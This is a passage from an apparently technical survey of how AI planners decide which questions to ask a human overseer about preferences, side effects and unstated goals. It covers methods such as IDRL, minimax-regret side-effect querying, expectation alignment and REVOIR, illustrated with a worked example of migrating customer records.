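Viappiani and Boutilier also prove worst-case guarantees for two models of how people mistakenly choose the wrong option. In *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries*, they analyse the same connection for regret-based methods. These results depend on the overseer's ability to compare whole plans, which is hard when the plans are long policies.

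### Asking during the search for a plan

The AI can also ask for guidance before it has a complete plan. *Preference-Guided Planning* (Das, Doppa and colleagues, 2018) uses a hierarchical task network planner, which breaks a task into smaller ones. For instance, it might divide building a house into the foundation, walls and roof, then divide the foundation into digging, laying steel bars and pouring concrete.

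There are often several ways to break down a task. The planner scores each one by simulating a few steps, then estimating the length of the plan and counting the goals still unmet. It converts the scores into probabilities. If these are too evenly spread, as measured by entropy, it queries an expert. The expert answers with a rule, such as "if there is space on the table, put the block there instead of stacking it", and decides how widely it applies. The planner reuses the rule wherever it fits.

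Das and colleagues compared this planner with three others. One took all the expert's advice before it started, one asked at random moments, and one took no advice. The planner that asked when it was uncertain solved the most problems within the time limit in all 12 test domains and produced the shortest plans on average. Where its rules applied, they influenced the decision 87 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for advice given in advance. Experts find it hard to give useful advice in advance because they don't know which situations the planner will reach.

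The researchers played the expert themselves, so the experiments don't show how well other people would answer. The planner also uses advice to guide its search, not to define the best plan. In the experiments, the researchers judged plans only by length, counting shorter ones as better.

Entropy is also an imperfect signal for when to ask. It is highest when all the options have the same score, which may mean that the choice between them doesn't matter. But asking early could still save the company's AI a lot of work. If the overseer won't allow outside contractors, for example, the AI can find this out before it builds dozens of plans that use them.

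### Learning only the difference

*Information Directed Reward Learning* (IDRL) combines Thompson sampling with questions about the difference between two plans. Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021) introduce it in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, using the example of a robot that collects food for a person.

The robot can take only four steps, and walls block some routes. There are four kinds of food (a cherry, a pear, an apple and some corn). The robot doesn't know how much the person likes each one, but it can ask for ratings. Only two routes could be best. Both collect the cherry and neither collects the pear, so the robot only needs ratings for the apple and the corn. IDRL solves the problem with two questions, while a method that tried to learn the whole reward function would ask about all four foods.

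In a larger problem, IDRL repeats these steps:

1. It uses Thompson sampling to find a small set of candidate policies that could be best.
2. It chooses the two candidates whose difference in value is most uncertain.
3. It asks the question with the highest information gain about that difference.
4. It uses the answer to update its beliefs about the reward function.

When the questions run out, IDRL averages over its remaining beliefs and finds the best policy for the average reward function.

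Lindner and colleagues considered asking directly for information about which policy is best, but the AI would then need a probability for every possible policy, and it might waste questions trying to separate policies that are almost equally good. IDRL instead looks at the difference in value between policies, so it focuses more on pairs where that difference could be large.

The calculation is simple if the beliefs about the rewards follow a normal distribution. Let d be the difference between the two policies' visit frequencies and Σ the matrix that records how uncertain each reward is and how the rewards vary together. The uncertainty about the difference in value is then

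variance = dᵀ Σ d

A reward doesn't affect the difference in return between two policies if both collect it equally often. Information Directed Reward Learning (IDRL) picks the pair of policies whose difference in return has the largest variance, then chooses the question it expects to reduce that variance most. It can ask a person to rate one state, rate a whole trajectory or compare two trajectories.

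For A and B, the difference in scores is 3 for speed, −3 for reliability and 0 for privacy. The weight of speed is fixed, so only uncertainty about R matters. Unlike the current solution rule, IDRL would therefore not ask about privacy. If we add plan F to the list, the most uncertain pair is B and F, whose difference is 1 + 3R − 3P. There would then be a good reason for IDRL to ask about privacy.

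IDRL would still not choose the best question about R. Like ordinary information gain, it ranks "Is R at least 1.25?" above "Is R at least 1?", although only the second is certain to settle the choice. This is because IDRL selects questions to reduce uncertainty about how much better one plan is, while the company only needs to know which plan is better.

If IDRL kept halving the range of R until only one plan could be best, it would need two questions on average instead of one. It can stop at that point only if it updates its candidate plans. If the overseer says R is at least 1.25, new draws lead only to B, leaving nothing to compare. An AI that kept A on the list to save computing time could keep asking how much better B is than A.

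### How well IDRL worked

Lindner and colleagues tested IDRL on two simulated robots, a swimmer and a four-legged "ant", that had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. The learner asked for ratings of short clips of movement. After 20 questions, the regret of the policies it had learned was:

| How the learner chose questions | Swimmer | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the whole reward function | 13.3 | 17.2 |
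| Expected improvement on the highest rating so far | 12.0 | 17.5 |
| IDRL, with candidates updated after each question | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, with candidates updated only once | 7.6 | 12 |

The other methods' queries covered all parts of the corridor. IDRL's queries began with clips near the robot's starting position and moved further along once the robot had learned to reach those places. IDRL found much better policies, but its estimate of the reward function was not necessarily more accurate overall. In some smaller test problems, its average error across all states was usually larger than the other methods', because its queries had left out states that didn't affect the choice of policy.

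The advantage was smaller in other tests. In a driving simulator, IDRL did only slightly better than ordinary information gain. Lindner and colleagues also tried a version with neural networks on eight standard robot tasks, using 1,400 comparisons of short clips. On average it learned good policies faster than the alternatives, and it was clearly better on some tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop. But it did worse than choosing questions at random on a few, including a running task called HalfCheetah, even though they had tuned the settings only on that task.

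IDRL also needs much more computing time. In the corridor tests it ran for about 40 hours, compared with two or three hours for the other methods. Updating the candidates only once reduced this to about 20 hours for the swimmer and 10 for the ant, but led to the higher regret shown in the last row of the table. The neural network version took about four times as long as the other methods. The extra computing time is worthwhile if an expert's time is expensive, but a person who has to wait hours for the next question may find it inconvenient.

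In all these experiments, a computer answered the questions using a reward function hidden from the learner. In the corridor, it rated each clip by how fast the robot was moving towards the goal. The results therefore show that IDRL can choose useful questions, but not that people could answer them well.

### Choosing comparisons by regret or agreement

Wilde, Kulić and Smith proposed another way to focus on the choice of plan in 2020. Their method looks for two reward functions that are both likely and that recommend very different plans. It scores each pair as follows:

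score = p(r₁) × p(r₂) × [ regret(x₂, r₁) + regret(x₁, r₂) ]

Here x₁ is the best plan under r₁ and x₂ is the best under r₂. The person then compares the two plans from the highest-scoring pair.

In the records example, all the weights in the rectangle are equally likely, so only the regrets matter. The regrets are largest for a pair with R = 0.5 and R = 2. B would lose 1.5 points in the first case and A would lose 3 in the second, for a total of 4.5. The method would therefore have the overseer say whether they prefer A or B, which settles the choice in one question.

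This method requires finding the best plan for any reward function, and Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) consider this its main practical problem in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*. It also works only for comparisons of complete trajectories. It did worse in Lindner and colleagues' tests than Wilde and his colleagues had reported, and Lindner and colleagues could not find out why because the original code wasn't public. They had changed how the method measured regret, because the original used a ratio that makes sense only if all rewards are positive.

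Ellis and colleagues let the designer decide which differences between reward functions matter. The designer supplies a function f(r₁, r₂) that measures how well two reward functions agree for the intended use. The best question is the one whose answer is expected to make two reward functions, drawn at random from the updated beliefs, agree most closely. The method compares the draws with each other because the true reward function is unknown.

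Suppose that for the company, two reward functions agree if they recommend the same plan. Before any questions, there is a 5/9 chance that two random draws agree. The chances after each possible question are:

| Question | Average chance of agreement afterwards |
|---|---|
| Is P at least 1.5? | 5/9 |
| Is R at least 1.25? | 7/9 |
| Is R at least 1? | 1 |

With this definition of agreement, the AI would ask the right question. But this definition treats all disagreements alike, even if two plans differ by only a fraction of a point. Measuring regret instead would avoid this. Ordinary information gain is also a special case of the method, in which f rewards certainty about every part of the reward function.

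### How many answers it takes

Statisticians study similar problems under the name *pure exploration*, in which a learner can gather information freely and only its final choice counts. Lindner and colleagues show that with a finite number of states and actions, a fixed list of policies and suitable questions, their problem is a *transductive linear bandit*, which Fiez and colleagues defined in 2019. A transductive linear bandit has one list of options, z, and another of possible measurements, x. Measuring x gives x · θ plus a random error, where θ is a set of unknown weights. The aim is to find the option with the highest z · θ using as few measurements as possible.

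In each round, Fiez and colleagues' algorithm, RAGE, plans a mix of measurements to reduce the largest uncertainty about the difference between any two options that could still be best. IDRL has a similar aim, but it chooses each new question based on the answers so far and uses Thompson sampling to decide which options to consider. This similarity alone does not give IDRL a guarantee about how many questions it needs.

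The number depends heavily on how close the best plans are. Suppose the overseer can estimate R directly, but each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The resulting error in the difference between A and B is 1.5 points, and averaging n estimates reduces it to 1.5/√n. If R is really 2, B leads by 3 points, which is twice the error from a single estimate. If R is 1.1, B leads by only 0.3 points, and the company would need 100 estimates to reach the same ratio.

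An AI that insists on finding the best plan would therefore ask the most questions when a mistake would matter least. In the second case, 100 questions would prevent a loss of at most 0.3 points. This is a reason to stop asking once the expected loss is small, as Chajewska and colleagues' program does.

### A plan missing from the list

Suppose the AI could have come up with another plan, H, which scores 7 for speed, 7 for reliability and 6 for privacy. H beats B by 2 points whatever the weights are. It beats A by 3R − 1, which is at least 0.5 because R can't be lower than 0.5. It also beats C and D. H is necessarily optimal, so the company could adopt it without asking the overseer anything.

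If the AI never generates H, no question about A, B, C and D will reveal it. Suppose the overseer says that R is at least 1. B is then necessarily optimal among the four plans, with a maximum regret of zero. Both results are correct for those four plans, but the company still loses 2 points by following B.

Improving the list can help much more than learning about the overseer. With the original four plans, knowing R exactly would gain the company 0.25 points on average, while finding H would gain it 2. When the AI has found only a few plans, it may do better to plan for longer before asking the overseer anything.

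A perfect planner would find H on the first draw of Thompson sampling, because H is best under any weights it could draw. But planners for large problems often return a good plan without proving it is the best. Regan and Boutilier's guarantee for incomplete lists doesn't help here, because it requires knowing how much better the best missing plan could be. The company would have to search for plans like H to find that out.

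An AI that chose a pair of plans only for diversity would pick A and D, which are the furthest apart by straight-line distance between feature scores, and would leave out both B and H. An AI using the integrated preference function would choose H, which is worth 24.75 points on average on its own, compared with 23 for the overseer's choice between A and B.

The AI can reduce the problem by searching again after each answer. Once an answer shows that R is at least 1, the AI can look for plans that beat B under those weights. If a thorough search finds none, the company has some reason to trust its list, but not proof unless the planner can rule out every plan it hasn't built.

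### Using what was learned for the next decision

An AI that asks only what the current choice requires may learn little that helps with the next one. Suppose the company also has to move its old invoices, and the AI proposes two plans. They are equally reliable, so the overseer's answer about R doesn't help the AI choose between them. One plan scores 9 for speed and 3 for privacy, and the other scores 5 for speed and 6 for privacy. The first plan leads by 4 − 3P, so it is better only if P is below 4/3.

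How much this matters depends on what the AI remembers. If it kept its full beliefs, it would still know that P could be anywhere from 0 to 3. It could then ask whether P is at least 4/3, which would raise the expected score by 0.89 points. If it kept only the average weights, it would treat P as 1.5 and choose the second plan. The company could then lose up to 4 points with no sign that anything was wrong.

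Lindner and colleagues chose to learn a reward function partly because policies tend to transfer poorly to new environments. But they acknowledge that IDRL might not be the best way to learn a reward function that transfers well, since it focuses on finding a good policy for one environment. They suggest that future versions could choose questions that lead to good policies across a range of environments.

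Ellis and colleagues' method can do something similar if the designer has examples from the next task, because f can measure agreement on those examples. They tested this in three settings:

- In an artificial problem with 15 features, the features had a different distribution in the new task.
- In a simulated feeding task, the program learned where to place a spoon by asking about one robot arm, then applied the result to another.
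- In a writing task, it asked about comments from a Reddit forum on veterinary advice and used what it learned to judge comments about philosophy.

The versions of the method designed for transfer did better than ordinary information gain in all three, and Ellis and colleagues report improvements of up to 85 percent. As in the IDRL experiments, the answers came from a simulated person, who agreed with the true reward function about 95 percent of the time. In the writing task, the true reward functions were random combinations of measures such as readability and sentiment, so the experiment didn't test whether a person's idea of good writing carries over from one subject to another.

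If the company can reach the overseer again, the AI can wait until the invoices come up and ask about privacy then. Asking in advance makes more sense if the overseer might not be available. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the company will have to move the invoices while the overseer is away. Asking now whether P is at least 4/3 is then worth 0.44 points, compared with 0.25 points for the best question about the original four plans.

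## Asking about side effects and unstated goals

So far the overseer has been unsure how much speed, reliability and privacy should count. But an overseer can also be sure about the main goal and mention nothing else. Suppose the overseer asks for the records to be moved to the new system by Monday, without mentioning the customer website, the account numbers or the old backups. A plan might change any of these.

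### What silence can mean

The overseer may not have mentioned the backups because nobody needs them any more, in which case the AI is free to overwrite them. Or the overseer may never have considered that anyone would overwrite a backup. The instruction is the same in both cases, so the AI can't tell from it whether it has permission.

*Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) describes a person who asks a robot for a cup of tea. The person won't mention water, because they can't imagine making tea without it. Asking "Are you sure that's all you want?" won't help, because the person believes it is. It does help to ask about a specific fact, such as whether they would mind tea without water.

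If an AI asked about every fact in this way, the overseer would soon lose patience, so researchers have looked for ways to find the few facts the AI needs to ask about.

### Which effects are worth asking about

Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, use "feature" for any fact about the world that a plan could change, such as whether a door is open. They sort features into three groups:

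- *Free* features are those the AI knows it may change. The location of the records is one, because the goal requires changing it.
- *Locked* features are those the AI knows it must leave alone.
- *Unknown* features are all the others.

Until the overseer says otherwise, the AI treats unknown features as locked. A plan is safe if it changes only free features. For policies, this means adding a constraint to the usual linear program that sets the visit frequency f(s, a) to zero in every state s where a locked or unknown feature differs from its starting value.

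Suppose the company has settled on R = 2 and P = 1, so it knows what each plan is worth. The AI has also worked out what each plan would change along the way:

| Plan | Value | Unknown features it would change |
|---|---|---|
| B | 25 | Website (goes offline), passwords (customers need new ones) |
| A | 22 | Account numbers |
| D | 19 | None |
| C | 18 | Old backups |

The AI can follow D without asking anything, but permission to make some changes could gain up to 6 points. To find out which features matter, Zhang and colleagues look for every plan that would be the best safe plan under some combination of answers:

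1. The AI first assumes that all unknown features are free. The best plan is then B, so the website and the passwords are relevant.
2. It then locks combinations of the relevant features, smallest first, and finds the best remaining plan each time. Locking either the website or the passwords leads to A, which makes the account numbers relevant too.
3. It repeats this with the longer list. If it also locks the account numbers, the best plan is D, which adds nothing to the list.
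4. It stops when it has covered every combination of relevant features.

The AI doesn't need to ask whether it may overwrite the backups, whatever the answers to its other questions are. Only plan C overwrites them, and plan D is better than C and needs no permission.

The AI can also skip some combinations. For example, locking only the account numbers can't change the best plan, because B leaves them alone. Three relevant features have eight combinations, but the AI has to solve only five planning problems. The worst case is still 2ⁿ problems for n relevant features. In Zhang and colleagues' own example, a robot has to cross an office to turn off a switch, and might dirty a carpet, move boxes or open doors on the way. The method drops one box and one door that no best route would touch, and skips 11 of the 16 combinations of the four relevant features.

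If the AI can ask one question at a time, early answers can make later questions unnecessary. Suppose it asks about the website first. If the overseer refuses, B is ruled out, so the AI need not ask about passwords. If the overseer allows both of B's changes, the AI need not ask about account numbers.

### Choosing a limited number of questions

Zhang and colleagues also consider an AI that may interrupt the overseer only once, to ask about at most k features. They choose the features by minimax regret, where the regret of a question is how much more the AI could have gained by asking about k other features.

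Let q be the set of features the AI asks about and c the set that the overseer would really allow it to change. The AI may then change only features that are in both sets, besides those it already knew were free. If u(q, c) is the value of the best safe plan after the answer, the largest possible regret of asking about q is

MR(q) = max over q′ and c of [ u(q′, c) − u(q, c) ]

where q′ is any other set of k features. For the records, this gives:

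| Features in the question | Worst case | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|
| Account numbers | – | 0 |
| Website | Account numbers may change | 3 |
| Passwords | Account numbers may change | 3 |
| Website and passwords | Only account numbers may change | 3 |
| Website and account numbers | Only website and passwords may change | 6 |
| Passwords and account numbers | Only website and passwords may change | 6 |

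If the AI can ask about only one feature, it should ask about the account numbers, because B needs two permissions and one answer can't provide both. If it can ask about two, it should ask about the website and the passwords instead. A program that kept the best single feature and added a second would choose the wrong pair.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 1,500 random layouts of a 6 × 6 grid with ten carpets, where a robot didn't know which carpets it was allowed to dirty. Their search always found a question as good as exhaustive search did, in much less time. A simpler method, which adds features greedily, often did as well when the question covered only a few carpets, but did worse than the search as the number grew. When the robot could ask about nearly all the carpets, even a random choice was good. Choosing carefully helped most when the robot could ask about four of ten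 relevant carpets.

Permission can also have conditions. A robot might be allowed to open a door only if it closes it again, so "May I open this door?" and "May I leave it open?" are separate questions. The greedy method used both its questions on one door, because two yeses would let the robot go through and leave it open. The minimax method asked one question about the door and one about the carpet, since closing a door takes only one extra step.

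The AI can use shortcuts to choose its questions without becoming less safe, because it still changes only what the overseer has allowed. A badly chosen question wastes time and may leave the AI with a worse plan than necessary. A more serious limitation is that permission is all or nothing. The overseer might accept an evening without the website to gain 6 points but not to gain 1, and the labels "free" and "locked" can't express that preference.

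### Finding any safe plan

If D were not available, every plan would change something the overseer hadn't mentioned. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) study this case in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*. The AI asks about one feature at a time until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists. If none exists, it tells the overseer that it can't do the task safely. It tries to ask as few questions as possible on average, given a probability that each feature is free to change.

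One of their examples can be restated for the records. Suppose only two plans are possible, and both take the website offline. The first also resets passwords, and the second also changes account numbers. There is a 50 percent chance that the overseer would allow the website to go offline and a 60 percent chance that the overseer would allow each of the other changes.

Asking about the website first takes 1 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.4) = 1.7 questions on average, because a refusal rules out both plans at once. If the overseer allows the website, the AI asks about passwords, and asks about account numbers only if the overseer refuses passwords. If the AI instead picked the plan most likely to be safe and started with its most likely permission, it would ask about passwords or account numbers first, which takes 2.24 questions on average.

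To choose questions in larger problems, Zhang and colleagues keep track of progress towards both possible endings. No safe plan exists if every plan changes at least one locked feature. To prove that a safe plan does exist, they use *blocking sets*, the smallest sets of features that would rule out every plan if the overseer locked them all. (Their term is "irreducible infeasible sets".) In the example, the website is one blocking set, and the passwords and account numbers together are another. A safe plan exists once every blocking set contains a free feature. Each feature then gets a score:

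score = Pr(free) × share of remaining blocking sets that contain it + Pr(locked) × share of remaining plans that change it

The website scores 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75, and the other two each score 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.5, so the AI correctly starts with the website.

The score can be misleading when one ending is much more likely than the other. If the chance of permission is 90 percent for the website and 10 percent for each of the others, the website still scores highest, so the AI asks about it first and needs 2.71 questions on average. Asking about the passwords first would take only 2.09, because the first two answers will probably be refusals, which are enough to rule out every plan. Zhang and colleagues give a second, slower formula that accounts for how likely a safe plan is, and it gets this case right.

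In grid tests with 10 to 14 carpets and 200 random layouts per setting, both formulas came close to the best possible number of questions. Finding the best question took about 41 seconds with 14 carpets, far longer than either formula took. As in Wang and Boutilier's method, wrong probabilities may lead to extra questions, but they don't make the chosen plan less safe.

### Working back from what the overseer expected

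An overseer's instructions also contain clues about what the overseer left unsaid. In the tea example, the person tells the robot to fetch a ladder, climb up to the good tea leaves and use those to make the tea. The robot can't climb ladders, but if it knows what the person believes about it, it can work out what they expect the kitchen to look like afterwards. That expected result must include everything the person wants, but it also includes some things they don't care about, such as where the ladder ends up.

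If the robot can produce everything in the expected result another way, it doesn't need to ask anything. Otherwise, it asks about individual facts until it finds a plan that is sure to satisfy the person or learns that there isn't one. Mechergui and Sreedharan tested this on 25 standard planning problems, after deleting one item at random from each goal and altering the simulated person's beliefs. In 13 of them, the program didn't need to ask any questions. In the other 12, it asked about between 28 and 95 percent of the facts it could have asked about, with the largest share in problems about stacking blocks.

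The same researchers applied the idea to reward functions in *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024), which treats a stated reward as the person's attempt to get certain behaviour from the AI. For example, a supervisor might confuse two switches, one leading to a safe outcome and the other to an unsafe one. Any reward that would produce the safe outcome if they were right about the switches will then produce the unsafe one in reality. Searching for the supervisor's "true" reward therefore doesn't help, and the AI should instead work out what the supervisor expected to happen.

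Suppose the company's overseer rewards the AI for finishing by Monday, and believes that the fastest method uses only the company's own staff and always includes a test copy. The AI solves the planning problem as the overseer imagines it and makes two lists:

- States that no optimal policy visits may be ones the overseer wants to avoid. "A contractor has access to customer files" is on this list.
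- States that every optimal policy visits may be ones the overseer wants to reach. "The test copy is finished" is on this list.

The AI then looks for a policy that satisfies both lists in the real situation. If there isn't one, it uses a linear program to find the states where the conflict occurs and asks about them: "Do I need to avoid this?" or "Do I need to reach this?"

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the method on five kinds of grid problem, each in four sizes. The average number of questions ranged from 1.4 to about 14, and even the largest grids took less than four minutes. They compared the method with a version of inverse reward design, which treats the stated reward as evidence about a true one and doesn't ask questions. The policies from inverse reward design violated between 0.9 and 6 of the simulated person's expectations on average.

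They also ran the 2018 method of Zhang and colleagues with every feature unknown, and it solved none of the problems within 30 minutes. It spent the time computing all the policies that could be best, which is practical only when few features are relevant. The newer method avoids that calculation but requires the AI to have a model of what the overseer believes. Its guarantee against violated expectations holds only if that model is right and the overseer answers correctly. In the experiments, the program had the correct model and a computer supplied the answers.

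### Steps that seemed unavoidable

The method in *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou et al., 2026) doesn't require the AI to know exactly what the overseer believes. It starts from *bottlenecks*, states that every route to the goal passes through. A tourist who asks the way to a museum may expect to cross the river and walk through the city centre, and may be looking forward to both. They don't mention this because every route they know goes that way, so a guide who knows the metro may take them underground instead.

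The test copy could be a bottleneck for the company's overseer. If the overseer thinks nobody can move the records without making a test copy, they won't ask for one, even if they plan to show it to the auditors. But the AI may know how to transfer the records directly, without making a test copy.

The AI begins with a set of beliefs the overseer might have, and collects the bottlenecks under each as candidates for unstated goals. It then works out which candidates it can achieve together. If one plan achieves them all, the AI follows it without asking. Otherwise, it asks about candidates until one plan achieves all those the overseer hasn't ruled out, or until it finds that no plan can achieve all the goals the overseer has confirmed.

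This keeps the number of questions low, but sometimes by doing unnecessary work. If a test copy takes two days and the overseer doesn't care about it, asking a ten-second question would have been faster. Tulli and colleagues prefer shorter plans only as a tie-breaker, because they give far more weight to avoiding questions than to anything else.

They also state a theorem that the AI should first ask about candidates it can't achieve under any plan. This isn't true for all probabilities. Suppose the overseer has a 10 percent chance of wanting one impossible candidate and a 90 percent chance of wanting each of two others, which the AI can achieve separately but not together. Starting with the impossible one takes 2.71 questions on average. Starting with one of the others takes 2.09, because two yeses prove that no plan will do. The proof assumes that the AI will eventually have to ask about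 the impossible candidate, but here it usually doesn't. Asking in the wrong order takes more of the overseer's time but doesn't affect the guarantee.

On 8 × 8 grids, the method reduced the average number of questions from 11.6 to 3.2 in three kinds of problem. In a fourth, where rooms connect through doors, both methods averaged 3.2 questions. Each setting had only three runs, and the preparation took more than five minutes.

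Tulli and colleagues also showed 54 people two robots, one that asked about everything and one that asked a single question about a bottleneck. Of the participants, 68.5 percent would rather buy the second. The preference was clearer for a tour guide, where the first robot asked 22 questions, than for an office assistant, where it asked five. The office assistant result was not statistically significant. When participants chose answers to the robots' questions, only 68.1 percent of their choices matched the best way of doing the task, although the method assumes that every answer is correct.

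### Choosing the form of the question

The overseer could also react to the AI's actions instead of answering questions about particular facts. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) let a robot choose among several ways of asking for such reactions, because they differ in how much effort they take and how much they reveal.

In the main example, a robot must reach a goal without breaking vases. A person can approve or reject an action, correct it, choose the safer of two actions, or demonstrate a safe one. The robot can also record where the person looks. In richer versions of approval and correction, the person also says whether the damage is mild or severe. The robot turns every response into the same labels (no side effect, mild or severe) and trains a classifier to predict the label in situations it hasn't asked about. It then assigns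 a penalty of 0, 5 or 10 points based on the predicted label.

If the person must choose between two safe actions, they pick one at random, and the robot wrongly labels the other unacceptable. After a correction, the robot treats every action except the one the person chose as unacceptable, even if others are safe. Approval avoids these mistakes but provides information about only one action at a time.

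The robot asks in batches. It first groups similar situations and selects more from the groups where recent feedback contradicted its predictions. It then picks the format with the highest score:

score = Pr(answer) ÷ (remaining gap × cost) + √(log t ÷ (n + ε))

The remaining gap is how far the robot's predictions differed from the person's feedback after the robot last used the format. The second term favours formats the robot has seldom tried. In this term, t is the number of rounds so far, n is how often the robot has received feedback in that format, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

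Suppose the company's overseer responds to 90 percent of requests for approval and 60 percent of requests for corrections. An approval takes 1 unit of effort and leaves a gap of 0.4, while a correction takes 4 units and leaves a gap of 0.1. Without the second term, approval scores 0.9 ÷ (1 × 0.4) = 2.25 and correction scores 0.6 ÷ (4 × 0.1) = 1.5. Corrections teach the AI more, but the extra effort cancels that advantage, so they score lower because the overseer responds less often.

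Anand and Saisubramanian tested the method in four simulated environments and report that it learned efficiently from limited feedback. The robot has to know in advance how burdensome each feedback format is for the person and how often they will respond to it. The authors assume that any feedback the robot receives is immediate and accurate, and that a person's willingness to use a format never changes. But an overseer who is happy to correct one step may not want to correct fifty.

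### Effects missing from the description

Suppose plan D would also cut off a nightly data feed to the company's accountants, but the AI's description of the world doesn't include the feed. D then appears to change nothing, so the AI considers it safe and never asks about it. If the overseer refuses to let the website go offline or the account numbers change, the AI falls back on D. A cautious overseer is therefore more likely to end up with a plan whose harm is missing from the AI's description.

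The methods based on expectations have the same limitation. They allow the overseer to be wrong about what an action does, but they require the AI and the overseer to describe the world using the same facts, or at least facts that the AI can match up. If those facts don't include the feed, it can't be part of an expected result or a bottleneck.

A longer list of features may not require many more questions, since the AI asks only about features that could affect the best safe plan. Adding ten features that no good plan would change adds no questions. A vague entry such as "any file on the accounting server" would cover the feed without naming it, but it would also cover many harmless changes. Unless the overseer gave blanket permission for those changes, the AI might have no safe plan left.

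Another approach is to discourage side effects in general, without listing them or asking about them. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) proposes subtracting a penalty from the reward according to how far the agent's actions move the world away from a baseline. Unlike a locked feature, a penalty allows trade-offs. An agent would walk around a vase because breaking it saves little time, but would still break eggs to make an omelette because the task is worth more than the penalty.

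The baseline is hard to choose. If it is the world's starting state, an agent in a sushi restaurant has a reason to stop a customer from eating, because eating is irreversible. If it is the world as it would have been without the agent, an agent that earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt has a reason to put it back afterwards, because the vase would otherwise have broken. Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. They measure the damage by how much harder it becomes to reach other states, so breaking a hundred vases is penalized more than breaking one. But the agent can count only the states in its model, so it isn't penalized for cutting off a feed if the model doesn't distinguish a working feed from a broken one.

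Feedback on actions can reveal an effect that isn't listed. An overseer who sees the step "disconnect the old database" can reject it because of the feed, and the AI doesn't need to know why. Applying that answer to other situations is harder. In Anand and Saisubramanian's example, breaking a vase on carpet is a mild side effect and breaking one on a hard floor is severe. A robot whose description leaves out the type of floor would receive both "mild" and "severe" labels for what looks like the same action.

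## Language models that propose plans and ask questions

Every method so far needs somebody to list the features before the AI asks its first question, but a language model can start without a list. It can read the overseer's request, write several plans, guess what the overseer cares about and phrase a question, all in ordinary language. It might ask about the accountants' nightly data feed even though nobody had listed it as a feature.

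### What replaces the features and weights

In this approach, a possible reward function becomes a sentence, such as "The overseer would rather wait a week than lose any records." Sentences can easily express conditions and exceptions, which are awkward to fit into a weighted sum. But the AI can't subtract one sentence from another, or search all possible sentences with a linear program. A language model's judgement therefore takes the place of most of the calculations:

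| | With features and weights | With a language model |
|---|---|---|
| What the overseer might want | Ranges or probabilities for R and P | A few written hypotheses |
| How good a plan is | A weighted sum of its scores | The model's rating of the plan under each hypothesis |
| What an answer changes | The feasible set, or the probabilities within it | The model's rating of how well each hypothesis fits the conversation |
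| Which questions the AI considers | Bounds and comparisons in a fixed format | Any question the model writes |

Ordinary language is also less exact. People rarely say that a point of reliability is worth more than a point of speed. An overseer who says "Reliability is very important to me" could have an R of 0.8 or 1.8, and A is better in the first case.

### How REVOIR decides whether to ask

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues designed REVOIR (Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning) to estimate what a question is worth under these conditions. At each turn, it goes through five steps:

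1. A language model reads the conversation and writes several hypotheses about what the user wants.
2. The model rates how well each hypothesis fits the conversation, for example from 0 to 10. REVOIR divides each rating by the total to get a weight.
3. The model drafts one or more plans and scores each of them under every hypothesis. REVOIR keeps the draft with the highest weighted average, after subtracting any cost to the user.
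4. The model writes several questions. For each one, it plays a user who fits each hypothesis in turn and simulates that user's answer. It then updates the weights and plans again.
5. REVOIR compares the value of the best question, minus the cost of asking and answering it, with the value of acting now. It asks only if the question comes out ahead.

Suppose the company's overseer writes, "Please move our customer records to the new system, and be careful." The model drafts plans A and B and three hypotheses, which it rates 3, 5 and 2 for how well they fit the request:

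| Hypothesis | Weight | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed matters most | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Losing records would be worst | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Outsiders must not see customer files | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A's weighted average is 0.64 and B's is 0.70, so the AI should follow B if it acts without asking. It could first ask the overseer, "Would you accept a slower move if fewer records were damaged?" The predicted answer is "no" under the first hypothesis, "yes" under the second and "I don't mind" under the third. The AI would follow A after a "no", B after a "yes" and either plan after "I don't mind". Its expected score would then be 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.79. If the penalty for asking is 0.05, the net score is 0.74, so asking is better than acting immediately. If the penalty is 0.10, the AI should follow B without asking.

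Like the earlier question about P, "May outside contractors handle customer files?" isn't worth asking. Neither answer would put A ahead, so the expected score would stay at 0.70.

All the numbers in this calculation come from the model. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ask it for ratings instead of using the probabilities it assigns to pieces of text. Those probabilities could be used in Bayes' rule, but the researchers note that irrelevant details such as typos and length often affect them. Ratings avoid that problem but may still be inaccurate.

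The result also depends on the drafts. Suppose each draft has a probability δ of falling more than ε short of the best possible plan, and the values of plans differ by at most D. If REVOIR picks the best of K independent drafts, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove that its expected shortfall is at most

ε + (D − ε) × δᴷ

For example, if D is 1 and half of all drafts come within 0.05 of the best plan, the limit for five drafts is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5⁵, or about 0.08. If the model never drafts anything nearly as good as plan H, which beat all four original plans, δ is 1 and extra drafts don't help.

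### Acting first and accepting corrections

The calculation changes if the overseer can object after the AI has acted. Suppose that an overseer who cares most about speed would reject B, and the AI could then switch to A. If a correction costs 0.05, acting is worth

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.3 × (0.9 − 0.05) = 0.775

This is more than the 0.74 from asking, so the AI should start on B and wait for an objection.

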